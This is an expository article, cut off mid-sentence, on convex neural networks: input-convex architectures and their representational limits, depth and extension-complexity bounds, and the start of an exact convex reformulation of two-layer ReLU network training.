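# Convex neural networks with gating functions: what they can represent, what can be guaranteed about training them, and where convex reformulations stop

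## What is convex in a convex neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. For most networks, this search is not guaranteed to find the best weights, because the error as a function of the weights has dips and flat regions where a training algorithm can stop far from the best answer. Convexity is a mathematical property that can remove such traps, but the term "convex neural network" is used in three ways. It can mean a network whose output is convex in the data, a network whose training problem is convex in the weights, or, in more recent work, an ordinary network whose training problem is not convex but has an exact convex equivalent.

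### A two-layer network and its loss

Most of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network. It has one hidden layer of m units, and m is its width. Unit j has a weight vector uⱼ. It computes the weighted sum uⱼ·x of the input x and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. This operation, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A second layer adds up the results with output weights αⱼ:

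f(x) = α₁ max(0, u₁·x) + … + αₘ max(0, uₘ·x)

Appending a 1 to every input takes care of constant shifts. For n training points xᵢ with targets yᵢ, Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, write the training loss as

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²)

The first sum measures how poorly the network fits the data. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of all the weights, and β sets the penalty's strength.

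Multiplying αⱼ by a positive number and dividing uⱼ by the same number leaves the function f unchanged but alters the weight decay penalty, which is smallest when ‖uⱼ‖ = |αⱼ|. There, half the sum of squares equals the product |αⱼ|‖uⱼ‖. Zeger and Pilanci (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, stress that the penalty on each unit of an optimal network is therefore proportional to the size of the unit's contribution, not to its square. Penalties proportional to size tend to remove units altogether, while squared penalties only shrink them.

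### What convexity buys

A function g is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph: g(θa + (1 − θ)b) ≤ θg(a) + (1 − θ)g(b) for all a and b and every θ between 0 and 1. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. A convex programme is the problem of minimising a convex function subject to linear equations and to inequalities that require other convex functions to be at most zero.

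In a convex optimization problem, every local minimum is global. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose x has the lowest value among feasible points within some small distance, but a feasible point y further away has a lower value. The segment from x to y stays inside the feasible set, and by convexity the value at any point between them is at most a weighted average of the values at x and y, which is lower than the value at x. Points on the segment close to x therefore have lower values than x, which contradicts the assumption. So a method that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

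Convexity also helps us decide when to stop optimising. Every minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose feasible points each give a lower bound on the minimum. Suppose we want to minimise ½(w − 3)² + |w| over a single number w. For any v between −1 and 1 we have |w| ≥ vw, so the objective is at least ½(w − 3)² + vw, whose minimum is 3v − ½v². Setting v = 1 gives a bound of 2.5. The candidate w = 2.2 has value 2.52, so no w can improve on it by more than 0.02. The optimum is w = 2, with value exactly 2.5. Pilanci and Ergen point out that the dual of their convex reformulation also gives such a bound for a trained ReLU network, whatever method produced its weights.

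For convex programmes, the best dual bound normally equals the minimum. For non-convex problems there is usually a gap between them. Mishkin's *Convex Analysis of Non-Convex Neural Networks* lists this gap among the difficulties of non-convexity, along with saddle points, local minima and the fact that a point of zero slope need not be optimal. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) reports ten runs of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, on an artificial classification task that a two-layer ReLU network can solve perfectly. Four runs ended at suboptimal points, while every run of the paper's convex solver reached perfect accuracy. The experiment shows that these difficulties can affect actual training, though one synthetic task is weak evidence of how often they do so in practice.

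### Why ReLU training is not convex

Pilanci and Ergen say the training loss is non-convex because the units switch on and off and because the two layers of weights multiply each other. Both effects appear with one hidden unit and one data point. With x = 1, y = 1 and no weight decay, the loss is ½(α max(0, u) − 1)², where u is the hidden unit's input weight and α is its output weight.

- Product: (u, α) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give loss 0, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) gives ½(1.5625 − 1)² ≈ 0.16.
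- Switching: with α held at 1, u = −1 gives ½ and u = 1 gives 0, but their midpoint u = 0 gives ½, above the average of ¼.

The multiplication and the switching each make the loss nonconvex on their own, since the unit stays on throughout the product example and the output weight is fixed in the switching example. The switch also creates a bad local minimum. For every negative u the unit outputs zero and the loss is flat at ½, so gradient descent from u = −1 never moves. Weight decay helps only partly. In the product example, the loss at the midpoint stays above the average of the losses at the two ends until β reaches about 0.28.

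### Convex in what?

A network is convex in its inputs if, with the weights fixed, the output f(x) is a convex function of the data point x. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) achieves this by constraining the weights. A network is convex in its parameters if, with the data fixed, the training loss is a convex function of the weights. The simplest way to achieve this is to freeze the first layer, perhaps at random values, and train only the output weights, since the output is then linear in the trained weights.

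Convexity of the loss in the trained weights does not imply convexity of the output in the input, or vice versa. If two hidden units have fixed input weights u = 1 and u = −1, the network computes f(x) = α₁ max(0, x) + α₂ max(0, −x), and the squared error is convex in α₁ and α₂. But when α₁ = α₂ = −1, the output is −|x|, which is not convex in x. Conversely, a single unit α max(0, ux) with both weights trained and α ≥ 0 always has an output that is convex in x, but its loss is not convex in the weights. For example, if the data are generated by max(0, x) and include a positive input, the squared error is zero at (α, u) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) but positive at their midpoint.

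Some problems are non-convex as written but have the same solutions as a convex problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the toy example of minimising x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁/(1 + x₂²) ≤ 0 and (x₁ + x₂)² = 0. This is not a convex programme, because the inequality constraint function is not convex and the equality constraint function is not affine. However, the denominator is always positive, and a square is zero only when its base is zero, so the constraints are equivalent to x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0. Rewritten with these constraints, the problem is convex. Pilanci and Ergen's exact reformulation of training for sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks is of this type, though it takes far more work and many more variables.

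A training problem can be made convex by rewriting it and still be hard to solve. Zeger and Pilanci describe an approach by Haeffele and Vidal in which the unknown is the list F of the network's n outputs on the training points, rather than the weights. The penalty on F is the smallest weight penalty of any network that produces those outputs. For a wide class of penalties, the problem is convex in F, which helps establish when a local minimum is global. For general networks, however, the penalty on F has no explicit formula, and the convex problem is intractable.

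### Activation patterns, gates and the group lasso

On a finite data set the switching of a unit has only finitely many outcomes. The activation pattern of a hidden unit is the list of 0s and 1s that records on which training points the unit is active, meaning u·x ≥ 0. Zeger and Pilanci illustrate it with three points in the plane, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), an example they take from Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*. Four weight vectors are enough to produce every pattern:

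| Weight vector u | u·(2, 2) | u·(3, 3) | u·(1, 0) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 1 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 1 0 |
| (1, −2) | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 0 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −6 | −1 | 0 0 0 |

Only four of the eight possible lists of three binary digits occur, because the points (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction from the origin and no line through the origin can separate them.

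Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training points, and let D be the diagonal matrix with the pattern on its diagonal. The unit's outputs on the training set, max(0, Xu), then equal DXu, which is (2, 3, 0) for u = (−1, 2). As long as u moves without changing its pattern, the outputs are linear in u. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, write the condition for u to have the pattern D as (2D − I)Xu ≥ 0, where I is the identity matrix. This is one linear inequality per training point, so the vectors sharing a pattern form a convex cone.

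A gate is the rule that switches a unit on or off, here usually according to which side of a hyperplane the input lies on. In a ReLU unit, the gate and the linear part share the vector u, so training changes both at once. In a gated ReLU, a fixed vector g determines whether the unit is on and a trainable vector u gives the linear output, so D stays fixed during training.

With the patterns fixed, what remains looks like linear regression on the blocks of features D₁X, D₂X and so on, and the penalty that goes with it is the group lasso. The ordinary lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients:

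½‖Az − y‖² + β Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here A holds the features and z the coefficients. The one-number problem used above to illustrate the dual was a lasso with target 3, β = 1 and solution 2. For any target between −1 and 1, the solution would have been exactly 0. The group lasso divides the coefficients into blocks and penalises the sum of the blocks' Euclidean lengths, so a block's coefficients become zero together. Suppose A is the identity, β = 1 and the target is (3, 0.5). The lasso gives (2, 0). The group lasso, with both coefficients in one block, gives about (2.01, 0.34), and it would give (0, 0) for any target of length 1 or less. When each block holds the weights of one hidden unit, a unit whose block is zero can be removed from the network.

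### Infinitely many hidden units

In an early approach to convex training, *Convex Neural Networks* (2005), Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues considered a network that already contains every possible hidden unit, one for each weight vector, so that only the output weights have to be learned. The prediction is linear in those weights, so a convex loss plus λ times the sum of their absolute values is a convex function of those weights. Bengio and colleagues rightly call this lemma trivial, but the problem has infinitely many variables.

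The absolute-value penalty makes the idea usable, because it sets nearly all of those variables to zero. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, Bengio and colleagues proved that n training points call for at most n + 1 active units. Their algorithm looks for the units one at a time:

1. For each training point, compute the derivative qₜ of the loss with respect to the current prediction.
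2. Find the hidden unit h that maximises Σₜ qₜh(xₜ), the match between its outputs and those derivatives.
3. If the maximum is below λ, stop. Otherwise add the unit, optimise all the output weights again, and return to step 1.

The stopping test certifies that the solution is globally optimal. If no unit in the infinite collection matches the derivatives well enough to offset its penalty, no change to the output weights can lower the objective, even though the search has visited only a few units.

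Step 2 is now the only hard step. For units that output only a sign, it means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error. This is NP-hard as the input dimension grows, so no fast general method is believed to exist. With two inputs, an exact search takes on the order of n³ operations. For higher dimensions, Bengio and colleagues considered substitutes such as the linear support vector machine, but found on a toy data set that minimising a weighted hinge loss need not come close to the exact answer. When they also tuned the hidden weights by gradient descent, the network came close to the global optimum, though they could check this only on two-dimensional data. This tuning also reintroduces the non-convex training that the construction was supposed to avoid.

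Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, analysed the infinite-width problem for a family of units that includes the ReLU. A signed measure over all first-layer vectors of length 1 replaces the list of output weights, and its total variation replaces the sum of their absolute values. For a finite network with first-layer vectors of length 1, the penalty is again Σⱼ |αⱼ|, which is also what weight decay reduces to after balancing.

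Solving this problem would have a statistical benefit. If the target depends on the d inputs only through s directions, unknown in advance, Bach's bound on the excess error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(s+3)) with n training examples, compared with n^(−1/(d+3)) when nothing is known about the target. With 100 inputs and two relevant directions, the exponents are −1/5 and −1/103. Replacing the absolute values with squares turns the problem into a kernel method, which random first-layer weights can approximate with little computation, but it no longer adapts to the relevant directions. Freezing a random first layer is therefore an easy way to get convexity, but it gives up much of the reason to train a neural network.

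Keeping the absolute values requires searching for new units. Bach's algorithm, the conditional gradient method, also adds one unit per step, and for smooth losses its distance from the optimum after t steps shrinks like 1/t. Each step has to find the vector v of bounded length that maximises Σᵢ gᵢ max(0, v·xᵢ) for given numbers gᵢ. For threshold units, which output 0 or 1, Bach uses Guruswami and Raghavendra's result that it is NP-hard even to distinguish data that some hyperplane classifies almost perfectly from data on which every hyperplane does barely better than chance. Unless P = NP, this also rules out polynomial-time approximation within a constant factor, and a known reduction extends both conclusions to ReLU units. The 1/t rate therefore assumes a solution to an NP-hard problem at every step. Bach tried convex relaxations of the step based on semidefinite programming, but none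 gave a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the good statistical rates, and Bach left open whether such an algorithm exists.

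## Networks that are convex in their inputs

Convexity in the inputs is useful after training, when one wants to minimise the network's output over its input. Amos and colleagues designed input-convex neural networks (ICNNs) for predictions made this way, where the network scores each candidate answer and the prediction is the candidate with the lowest score. To complete a damaged image, for example, one holds the known pixels fixed and searches over the missing ones. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to choose, the network can score each action by its negative expected reward. If the score is convex in the candidate, a downhill search can find the best one.

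In other applications, the function being learned must itself be convex. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) mentions optimal transport, the problem of moving one probability distribution onto another while minimizing a total such as the squared distance moved. By Brenier's theorem, the best map for squared distance is the gradient of a convex function, so researchers train convex networks to learn it. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) lists control and generative modelling as further applications.

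### The construction and why it works

An ICNN with k layers computes

zᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ(Vᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ) for i = 0, …, k − 1, with V₀ = 0 and output f(x) = z_k.

The matrix Vᵢ holds the weights from one layer to the next, and Wᵢ connects the input x directly to each layer. The entries of Vᵢ must be non-negative, and the activation functions gᵢ must be convex and non-decreasing, as the ReLU is. The entries of Wᵢ and bᵢ can have any sign.

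The proof that f is convex is by induction on the layers. Suppose every entry of zᵢ is convex in x. Then each entry of Vᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ is a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients, plus an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), so it is a convex function h. For inputs a and b and θ between 0 and 1, this means h(θa + (1 − θ)b) ≤ θh(a) + (1 − θ)h(b). Applying g to both sides preserves the inequality because g is non-decreasing. Because g is convex, g of the right-hand side is at most θg(h(a)) + (1 − θ)g(h(b)). So g(h(x)) is convex, which makes every entry of zᵢ₊₁ convex. The base case is the first layer, where h is affine and therefore convex.

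In an ordinary network, two ReLU units can pass a number t to the next layer unchanged, because t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t), but the sign constraint rules out the negative weight this needs. Amos and colleagues therefore use direct connections to feed x into every layer. These connections preserve convexity because adding an affine function to a convex function leaves it convex.

For ReLU networks, minimising f over x is a linear programme, a convex programme whose objective and constraints are all linear. The reformulation replaces each equation z = max(0, a) with the two inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. These allow z to exceed max(0, a), but all later weights are non-negative, so a larger z can never lower the output, and some optimal solution satisfies the original equations. Amos and colleagues consider this exact method impractical. Their bundle entropy method instead collects the tangent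 planes of f at the points visited so far. Because f is convex, the maximum of these planes never exceeds f. Each round minimises that maximum plus an entropy term, which keeps every coordinate strictly between 0 and 1, and then adds the tangent plane at the new point. They typically stop after five rounds, and report that even then the answers are substantially better than those of gradient descent. The planes also give a lower bound on the minimum, as a dual problem does.

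### Convexity in some of the inputs

Convexity in everything is often more than an application needs. A network that scores captions for an image should be easy to minimise over the caption, but there is no reason for the score to be convex in the image. Amos and colleagues therefore also define a partially convex network. Write c for the unrestricted input and x for the convex one. An ordinary network processes c into hidden layers uᵢ, and a second path computes

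zᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ(Vᵢ(zᵢ ∘ [Aᵢuᵢ + aᵢ]₊) + Wᵢ(x ∘ (Bᵢuᵢ + dᵢ)) + Cᵢuᵢ + bᵢ),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and [·]₊ is the ReLU. Once c is fixed, everything computed from it is a constant. The factors that multiply zᵢ are non-negative, so what remains is an ICNN in x whose weights depend on c. A factor of zero removes a hidden unit from the convex path for that particular c. It works as a gate, though one that training adjusts, unlike the fixed gate of a gated ReLU.

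With k layers, this version can represent every ICNN with k layers and, as a function of c, every ordinary feedforward network with k layers. An ordinary network h is represented through the score x·h(c), which is linear in x. Adding the entropy term from the bundle method to this score gives a minimiser with entries 1/(1 + exp(hⱼ(c))), the sigmoid of −hⱼ(c). Many classifiers apply a sigmoid to their last layer, so they already solve a small convex problem of this type.

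### Training is still non-convex

Convexity in the inputs does not make the training problem convex, as Amos and colleagues stress. The single unit α max(0, ux) from the previous section is a counterexample.

The sign constraint also complicates training. Practitioners usually enforce it with projected gradient descent, taking an ordinary gradient step and then setting any negative entries of the Vᵢ to zero. *A lift for input-convex neural network training* (2026) points out that the standard guarantees for this method do not apply to ICNNs. For smooth convex problems, the error shrinks like 1/k after k steps, and for smooth non-convex problems, the method is guaranteed to approach a stationary point at a rate of 1/√k. Both results assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate, but the ICNN loss violates this where weights are zero, which is where the iterates tend to gather.

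Choosing the starting weights is also harder. Standard methods draw them symmetrically around zero so that the contributions to a unit's sum cancel on average, which does not happen when the weights are non-negative. Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, worked out how signals pass through layers with non-negative weights and used this to derive suitable starting values. These values give training a better start but do not guarantee its result.

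### Maxima of affine functions

No ICNN of any size can represent min(0, x), which an ordinary network computes with a single hidden unit as −max(0, −x). The function equals −1, 0 and 0 at x = −1, 0 and 1, but a convex function's value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1. Any convex function therefore differs from min(0, x) by at least ¼ at one of these three points.

Among convex functions there is no such gap. Chen, Shi and Zhang proved in 2019 that ICNNs can approximate any convex function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, measured by the largest error. (Gammer (2026), in *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes*, states the theorem for continuous convex functions on a cube.) The idea is that a convex function lies above all its tangent planes and touches each of them, so the maximum of enough tangent planes comes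 close to it everywhere. It remains to compute a maximum of affine functions L₁, …, L_N with an ICNN, and a chain with one unit per layer is enough:

z₁ = max(0, L₁ − L₂), z₂ = max(0, z₁ + L₂ − L₃), …, output z_{N−1} + L_N.

After the first step, z₁ + L₂ is the maximum of L₁ and L₂. After the second, z₂ + L₃ is the maximum of L₁, L₂ and L₃, and so on. Every weight between hidden units is 1, and all the subtractions happen in the direct connections from the input.

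Conversely, *SOC-ICNN* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) proves that every ReLU ICNN computes a maximum of finitely many affine functions. So ReLU ICNNs represent exactly these functions and approximate all other convex ones.

The chain needs N − 1 hidden layers for N affine pieces, which makes it impractically deep. It can be so thin only because the direct connections feed the input to each layer. For ordinary ReLU networks, *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width* (2017) shows that d + 1 units per layer are enough to approximate convex functions of d inputs.

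An ICNN with one wide hidden layer can represent the maximum of many more affine functions than it has hidden units. Gammer shows that with N units and d inputs, it can have as many affine pieces as N hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space into, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients "N choose j" for j from 0 to d. With 10 units and two inputs, this gives 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces. Gammer's count corrects the figure of 2^N given by Chen, Shi and Zhang, which would be 1,024 here and is too high because the units cannot switch on and off in every combination. For large N, the count grows like N^d/d!.

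### Differences of convex functions

Two ICNNs together can reach non-convex functions if one subtracts the output of one from that of the other. The product x₁x₂ is not convex, for example, but it equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², a difference of two convex functions. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, prove a general statement for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Any such network is the difference of two networks of the same size that have only non-negative weights. The trick is to store every intermediate value as a difference p − q and to use the identity

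max(p₁ − q₁, p₂ − q₂) = max(p₁ + q₂, p₂ + q₁) − (q₁ + q₂),

which moves the subtraction past the maximum. Repeating this layer by layer pushes all the subtractions to the output.

Since ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, differences of ICNNs can too. But minimising a difference of convex functions is not a convex problem, so using these differences gives up the easy optimisation over inputs that ICNNs were designed for.

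### What the sign constraint costs

A network can violate the sign constraint and still compute a convex function, so ICNNs may not cover all the convex functions that unrestricted networks of the same shape can compute.

Gagneux and colleagues prove that any convex function computed by a ReLU network with one hidden layer can also be computed by an ICNN with one hidden layer. If exactly one hidden unit switches on at a point along a line, and no other unit changes there, the slope of the output changes by a positive multiple of that unit's output weight. The slope of a convex function cannot decrease along a line, so the weight cannot be negative. Negative output weights are possible only if several units switch at the same place, and the function can then be rewritten without them. For example, 2 max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is convex although one output weight is negative, and it equals x +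 max(0, x), which is an ICNN with a direct connection from input to output.

With two hidden layers the answer changes. Let a₁ = max(0, x₁) and a₂ = max(0, x₂). Gagneux and colleagues study the function

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, a₂ − a₁ − 1) + max(0, 2a₁ + a₂ − ½).

The network has two units in each hidden layer, and the weight of −1 on a₁ breaks the ICNN rule. Call the two terms p and q. Along the line x₂ = 3 they take these values:

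| x₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| f = p + q | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The term p is not convex, since its slope falls from 0 to −1 at x₁ = 0. But the slope of q rises from 0 to 2 at the same point, so the slope of f still rises. The same thing happens off this line, because p bends downwards only where x₁ = 0 and x₂ > 1, and q is active at all those points. Working through the regions shows that f is the maximum of six affine functions, namely 0, x₂ − ½, 2x₁ − ½, 2x₁ + x₂ − ½, 2x₂ − 1½ and x₁ + 2x₂ − 1½.

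Gagneux and colleagues prove that no ICNN with two hidden layers of two units each computes f, even with direct connections from the input. The chain construction computes it with five hidden layers of one unit each. So ICNNs can still represent every convex piecewise linear function under the constraint, but they may need a larger network. This small example alone does not show how much larger.

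### Depth: the maximum of n numbers

The function MAXₙ, the largest of n input numbers, shows that the difference in depth can be arbitrarily large. Each maximum of linear functions v₁·x, …, v_m·x corresponds to a polytope, the smallest convex set that contains the points v₁, …, v_m. Adding two such functions corresponds to taking the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, and applying a ReLU corresponds to extending a polytope to the smallest convex set that also contains the origin. The direct connections shift polytopes. The sign constraint limits an ICNN to these operations, so it cannot subtract.

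For MAXₙ the polytope is a simplex: a line segment for n = 2, a triangle for n = 3, a tetrahedron for n = 4. A simplex can be written as a sum only of smaller copies of itself and single points. Adding polytopes therefore does not help build it, and each layer can contribute only one new corner.

*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that the minimum depth at which an ICNN can compute MAXₙ is n hidden layers, however wide the layers are. If the input also has a direct connection to the output, n − 1 hidden layers are enough. For n = 2, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) uses one hidden layer, and the chain above extends this to any n.

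An unrestricted network can instead compare the inputs in pairs, then compare the larger values in pairs, and so on until one remains. If earlier layers have computed two maxima a and b, the larger of the two is a + max(0, b − a). An ICNN cannot use this formula because it cannot subtract a. With 1,024 inputs, pairwise comparison takes 10 hidden layers, compared with 1,023 for the chain.

The gap exists even when there are few inputs. For every k, Bakaev and colleagues construct a convex function of three variables that no ICNN with k hidden layers can compute at any width, although an unrestricted network can compute it with two hidden layers and on the order of k² units.

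### How deep an unrestricted network has to be

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, meaning one made of finitely many affine pieces. Every such function of n variables is a sum of terms ±max(L₁, …, Lₙ₊₁) with affine Lᵢ. The tournament computes each maximum with about log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, so that many layers are always enough. A long-standing conjecture held that some functions need that many. Papers from 2024 and 2025, including those of Bakaev and colleagues and Hertrich and Loho, still describe it as an open question whether a constant number of layers is enough, but that description is now out of date.

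The first crack was a network with two hidden layers for MAX₅, where the conjecture required three. In August 2026, Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, gave exact formulas of this kind for MAX₅, MAX₆, MAX₇ and MAX₈. They looked for weighted sums of terms such as

max{max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₁, x₃), max(x₂, x₄) + max(x₃, x₅)}.

The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima of two coordinates, and the second computes the outer maximum. Reordering the inputs does not change MAXₙ, so Wang and Basu also gave equal weight to terms that differ only by a reordering. They then needed to check the formula only for inputs in decreasing order, where MAXₙ is x₁ and all the inner maxima are known. This leaves a system of linear equations for the weights, with 20 equations and 131 unknowns for MAX₅, and 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns for MAX₈.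 They solved these systems in exact arithmetic but could not do the same for MAX₉ and MAX₁₀, for which another group had already found formulas. Some weights in the MAX₅ formula are negative, so the resulting network is not an ICNN, although the function is convex.

Wang and Basu's result covered four particular functions and left the general question open. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues settled it in October 2026 in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*. They proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly, for any number of inputs. Two is the minimum, because one hidden layer is not enough even for MAX₃. They give two proofs, one with a version for the proof checker Lean, and two other groups found proofs at about the same time. The building blocks, max(γ·x, Σᵢ max(aᵢ·x, bᵢ·x)), resemble those of the computer search. A signed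 sum of them equals MAXₙ up to functions that depend on fewer directions, and those functions can be handled by induction.

The theorem is about exact representation; one hidden layer was already enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. It also limits only the depth, not the width. The explicit formula for MAXₙ has n! · 2ⁿ⁻² building blocks even before the induction, which is 960 for n = 5 and about 929 million for n = 10. Shorter formulas probably exist, but *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves width bounds at fixed depth, which imply that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of at least order n² to compute MAXₙ. The tournament has more layers, but its width is only proportional to n. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer shallow networks in practice. It does show that the depth gap between unrestricted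 networks and ICNNs is as wide as it could be, since MAXₙ takes two hidden layers in an unrestricted network and a number proportional to n in an ICNN.

### Size: the bound from extension complexity

Even a deep ICNN may have to be enormous. Hertrich and Loho show this using extension complexity, a notion from linear programming. The extension complexity of a polytope P is the smallest number of inequalities needed to describe P when additional variables are allowed, or more precisely, the smallest number of facets of any polytope, in any dimension, whose projection is P. For example, the set of points with |p₁| + … + |p_d| ≤ 1 has 2^d facets, which is more than a million for d = 20. With additional variables tᵢ, the same set is described by the inequalities tᵢ ≥ pᵢ, tᵢ ≥ −pᵢ and t₁ + … + t_d ≤ 1, of which there are only 41 for d = 20.

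The function that takes a vector c and returns the largest value of c·p over all points p in P is convex, with one linear piece for each corner of P. Suppose an ICNN computes this function with s units, each of which outputs the larger of two weighted sums (a ReLU is the case where one sum is zero). Replacing each unit with two inequalities, as in the linear programme for prediction, gives a description of the function with 2s inequalities. Duality turns this into a description of P of the same size, so the extension complexity of P is at most 2s. If P has no short description, no small ICNN can compute the function, at any depth.

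In maximum-weight matching, every pair among n people has a weight, and the task is to pair people up so that the total weight is as large as possible, with nobody in more than one pair. Edmonds found an efficient algorithm for this in 1965. But Rothvoß proved that the extension complexity of the matching polytope grows exponentially in n, so any ICNN that computes the largest total weight needs exponentially many units. The same is true for computing the length of the longest travelling salesperson tour, though no efficient algorithm is known for that problem.

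In machine learning an approximate answer is usually good enough, so Hertrich and Loho also consider ICNNs whose output may exceed the true value by a factor of up to 1 + ε. Their lower bound is then exponential in the smaller of n and 1/ε, which rules out networks whose size is polynomial in both. But at a fixed tolerance, such as 10%, the bound stops growing once n is large enough, so it barely constrains the size of networks that compute rough approximations.

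The matching result also does not prove that unrestricted networks are exponentially smaller, since nobody has shown that a small unrestricted network computes matchings. Hertrich and Loho leave open whether any function has such an exponential gap. Because every network is a difference of two networks with non-negative weights, they define the "virtual" extension complexity of a polytope P as the smallest total number of inequalities for two polytopes Q and R such that adding P to Q gives R. Up to a factor of 4, this number is a lower bound on the size of an unrestricted network. The open question then becomes whether subtracting the values of two linear programmes is much more powerful than solving one. They did not know of any polytope whose virtual extension complexity is provably smaller than its ordinary extension complexity.

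### Variants from 2026

Gagneux and colleagues note that ICNNs have scaled poorly, and several recent designs try to get more out of them without giving up convexity.

Liu and colleagues address the flat pieces. A ReLU ICNN has no curvature of its own and has to imitate a bowl with many facets. They prove a lower bound on how many. If the target function is curved at least as strongly as (μ/2)‖x‖² in every direction, a maximum of affine functions within ε of it needs at least a constant times (μ/ε)^(d/2) pieces in d dimensions. Their SOC-ICNN adds two kinds of terms to the output of an ordinary ICNN:

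(α/2)‖Bx + e‖² and λ‖Ax + d‖, with α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0.

All the matrices and vectors here are trainable. Both terms are convex, so their sum is too. The network can now represent quadratic functions and Euclidean distances exactly, and evaluating it takes the same order of time as before. Minimising its output over x changes from a linear programme to a second-order cone programme, which belongs to a somewhat larger class of convex problems.

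The lower bound of Liu and colleagues counts pieces, so it does not establish their conclusion that ReLU ICNNs use their parameters very inefficiently. By Gammer's formula, one hidden layer of N units can produce on the order of N^d pieces. With ten inputs, reducing the error by a factor of 100 requires ten billion times as many pieces, but the network can produce these with only ten times as many units. That increase in units is also enough to achieve the error reduction for the squared length ‖x‖², because one can approximate each coordinate's square separately. A built-in quadratic term still has a clear advantage for curved targets, but the advantage is not exponential in the dimension. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues report substantially better function approximation, but they claim only "competitive" quality for the decisions obtained by minimising the learned function, so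 the better fit does not seem to have led to clearly better decisions.

Hundrieser, Kong and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Hyper Input Convex Neural Networks for Shape Constrained Learning and Optimal Transport*, instead change the hidden units, combining ICNNs with maxout units to form HyCNNs. A unit that outputs max(a, b) is convex whenever a and b are, and it compares two hidden values without subtracting one from the other. This removes the obstacle behind the linear depth bound. Bakaev and colleagues point out that earlier work by Valerdi implies that ICNNs with pairwise maxima can compute MAXₙ in a number of layers proportional to log n. Hundrieser and colleagues prove that HyCNNs approximate quadratic functions to a given precision with exponentially fewer parameters than ICNNs. This saving is stronger than the one from adding a quadratic term by hand, because it comes from depth and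 doesn't require knowing in advance that the target is quadratic. They also report that HyCNNs train more reliably than ICNNs at scale. The theorem covers only quadratic functions, however, so experiments are needed to determine how much of the advantage carries over to other convex targets.

Pairwise maxima become indispensable when the function has to be monotone as well as convex. Gammer needs this for energy functions in the theory of elastic materials. The obvious approach is to take a ReLU ICNN and also restrict the signs of all the weights on the input, so that the output can never increase when an input does. Gammer proves that every such network with two inputs satisfies

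f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) + f(0, 1).

The function max(−x₁, −x₂) is convex and non-increasing in each input, but it makes the left side −1 and the right side 0. Any network of this type, no matter how large, is therefore off by at least ¼ at one of the four points. Bakaev and colleagues found the same obstacle with the signs of the inputs reversed, showing that ReLU networks with only non-negative weights cannot approximate max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. Gammer replaces the ReLUs with pairwise maxima, keeps the sign restrictions, and proves that the resulting networks can approximate all the energy functions in question.

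## The exact convex programme for two-layer ReLU networks

Input-convex networks are easy to minimise over their inputs, but training them remains a non-convex problem. Pilanci and Ergen instead made the training problem convex, for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with unrestricted weights. They build on the infinite-width problem of Bengio and Bach, where the hard step is the search for the next hidden unit. They split this search by activation pattern, and the search among units with the same pattern is a convex problem.

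### From weight decay to absolute values

Let y be the vector of the n targets. As the first section showed, the weight decay penalty on a unit with balanced weights is β|αⱼ|‖uⱼ‖. This product stays the same under rescaling, so we can now scale every uⱼ to length 1 and let αⱼ carry the size of the unit. The training problem becomes

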